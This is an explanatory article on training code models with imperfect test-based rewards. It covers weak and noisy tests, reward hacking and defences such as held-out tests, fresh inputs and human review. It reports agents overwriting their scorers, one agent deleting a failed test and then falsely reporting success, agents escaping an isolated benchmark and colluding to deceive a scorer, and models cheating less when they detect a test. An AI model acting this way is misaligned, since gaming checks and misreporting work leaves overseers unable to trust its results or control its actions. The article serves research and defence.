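
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight programs pass, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. A wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the group has no effect.

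Zheng and colleagues deliberately weakened tests to study the effect of using weak tests as rewards. They trained six versions of the same starting model on problems from CodeContests+. Five versions were rewarded for passing every test with an input length below a set threshold, which was 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000. The sixth had to pass every test. With the threshold at 100, a brute-force program that handles only small inputs gets the same reward as an efficient one.

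Zheng and colleagues then judged every version on LiveCodeBench's full test suites. On hard problems, versions trained with looser rewards more often exceeded the time or memory limit, while those trained with stricter rewards more often gave wrong answers or crashed. The share of problems solved hardly changed. This held whether or not the models could use Python or a terminal, and after the researchers reclassified the failures using runs with 100 times as much time.

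The trade-off seems to depend on how close the problems are to the limit of the model's ability. It appeared only on hard problems for a model with 32 billion parameters, but also on medium ones for a model with 7 billion. One plausible explanation is that neither a strictly trained model nor a loosely trained one solves such problems, because the first attempts the efficient algorithm and often gets it wrong, while the second writes a simple program that runs out of time.

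The flat total also hides changes in which problems the models solve. Zheng and colleagues mixed the weights of a loosely trained and a strictly trained version in various proportions, including some that exaggerated the difference between them. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solved at every proportion, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's failures shift towards whatever the reward leaves unchecked. It is weak evidence that loose tests are harmless, because the tests were loose only in leaving out large inputs, and still checked the answers on small ones. Scoring only on small inputs would also have overrated the versions trained with these tests.

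Rewarding speed directly is also risky, because wrong programs can be fast. When Chambon and colleagues simply rewarded shorter total running times, their models' pass@1 for correctness fell by 2% to 4%. They also tested rewards that count speed only if the program passes the correctness tests.

### Random errors and repeated errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards while training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for some groups of programs. Without errors, the trained model's average test score was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups changed this by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

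Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$, so at 20% it keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Errors within a group did more damage. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual test results, the final score was 0.852, compared with 0.883 when they reversed 10% of groups, although the lower figure comes from only two training runs.

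These random errors change each time a task comes up, so they partly cancel out, whereas a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such repeated errors by training a small model on 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra EvalPlus tests, about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times and kept everything else the same.

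Rewards during training were 8.37 points higher with the original tests. The two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks scored with the extra tests. The 95% upper bound on the loss from using the original tests was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang set before the experiment. Nearly all of the extra reward therefore came from the weaker tests rather than better programs.

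Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. About 48% were really wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the rest failed because of problems such as invalid inputs or mistakes in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extra tests, so none of the programs that training made more likely had passed them.

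Even so, the share of these programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The model seems to have kept its existing mistakes without learning to look for gaps in the tests. The share did not grow in two other small models either. But all three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and most runs lasted 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give a different result.

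Other experiments had much worse outcomes. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes adding problems with faulty tests to the training data, some with tests that accepted wrong programs and others with tests that might reject correct ones. Both kinds harmed training, with results ranging from an early plateau to complete collapse. False rejects may do harm by leading the model to abandon correct algorithms.

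*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, by the same factor $1-a-b$ that appears in the correction for test errors. For a given value of that factor, false accepts seem to do somewhat more harm than false rejects. In an experiment on code by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 when trained without errors. When the factor was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejects and 14.6 if most were false accepts.

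Checker errors are most damaging when the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain word. The model got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When the error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

This may explain why Zhang found so little harm. The wrong programs that passed in that experiment were mistakes on particular tasks. On the task with the most of these, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to repeat. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and length of training, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

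### Programs aimed at the tests

A program can be written to pass the tests rather than to do the task. The simplest example is a function that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. A leap-year function tested on 2023, 2024, 2000 and 1900 could pass with four stored answers and be wrong about every other year. Agents may also interfere with the tests or the scoring, or find the reference solution.

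Training can make cheating very common if the model has access to the scoring. In an experiment by Wu that Gupta and Joshi include, a small model could overwrite the program that scored it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. In a similar experiment by Khalifa, however, only two of eight reinforcement learning runs led to cheating.

Even a protected suite can fail when someone deliberately searches for its gaps. The survey also describes an audit in which an automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% after repeated attempts. An error rate measured on honest attempts doesn't predict how often a suite will fail against such a search.

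Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. These are the rates for some of the 20 models:

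| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of this table are far too large to be chance, but neighbouring models are hard to tell apart. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also include behaviour other than cheating on tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures are therefore not false-accept rates for a programming benchmark and are not suitable for correcting a score.

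Other measurements use different tasks and definitions. The British government's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating may be less common in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted.

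All these rates depend on how well the evaluators detect cheating. The UK AISI has a language model read each run and checks the model against examples that people found. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover cases the tool missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into the tasks so that software, rather than a reader, can detect when an agent takes one. Detection is reliable for these planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others.

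A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took one task designed to tempt models to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative. If it holds more widely, a low measured cheating rate may partly reflect the model detecting the test.

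### Defences and their limits

Held-out tests are the basic defence, but they work only while they aren't used for training or selection. Suppose a company compares 50 equally good versions of a model, and each version's score has an independent standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 4.5 points too high. Once the company has used the held-out tests to choose a version, it needs new tests to score that version fairly. Held-out tests can also miss the same errors as the visible tests, especially if the same people or the same generator produced both.

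Freshly generated inputs are very effective at catching programs that store the answers to published tests. A leap-year function that stores those answers and returns False for every other year has only a 0.4% chance of passing 20 new random years. Random inputs still miss rarer faults, so the fresh tests should include some aimed at likely mistakes. The tests also need correct expected outputs, and even the model that Liang and colleagues trained to write complete tests got fewer than half of them right.

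The harness should also keep the expected outputs, the reference program and the scoring code where the predicted program cannot read or change them. When scoring an agent, it can add the tests only after the agent has finished, as SWE-bench does. These measures don't help if the answers are public and the model has memorised them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the offline environment of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages to find ways to deceive the scorer.

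A gap between a model's scores on visible and hidden tests can reveal a problem. If a model passes 90% of tasks on the visible tests and 60% on the hidden ones, many of its programs fit the visible tests without doing the whole task. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) uses this comparison and recommends attacking the reward software with deliberately wrong answers before training. The size of the gap doesn't show its cause, because ordinary mistakes and faulty hidden tests also produce gaps. Faulty hidden tests partly explain why only about half of the suspicious programs in the MBPP experiment were wrong. If both suites have the same weakness, there may be no gap.

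A check that takes little compute can show before training which tasks need better tests. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted quite accurately which tasks would later reward such programs (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks where the sample contained at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Developers could therefore concentrate on improving the tests for a minority of tasks, though the check finds only mistakes that the untrained model already makes and the extra tests detect.

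Finally, people should read a random sample of the accepted programs. Stored test answers are usually obvious in a short function, but a sample can easily miss rare cheating. If 0.8% of accepted programs cheat, a sample of 100 has a 45% chance of containing none of them.

For agents, readers also need to see the commands, because the finished program may show no sign of what the agent did. Meta's HackBench tests whether language models can find cheating by reading these commands. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that it contains 169 runs with an average of 264 commands each, and that typically only one command in a run involves cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. People can miss cheating too. When peralice skimmed some of Fable 5.2's runs, the automated grader seemed to have flagged honest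 work, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.
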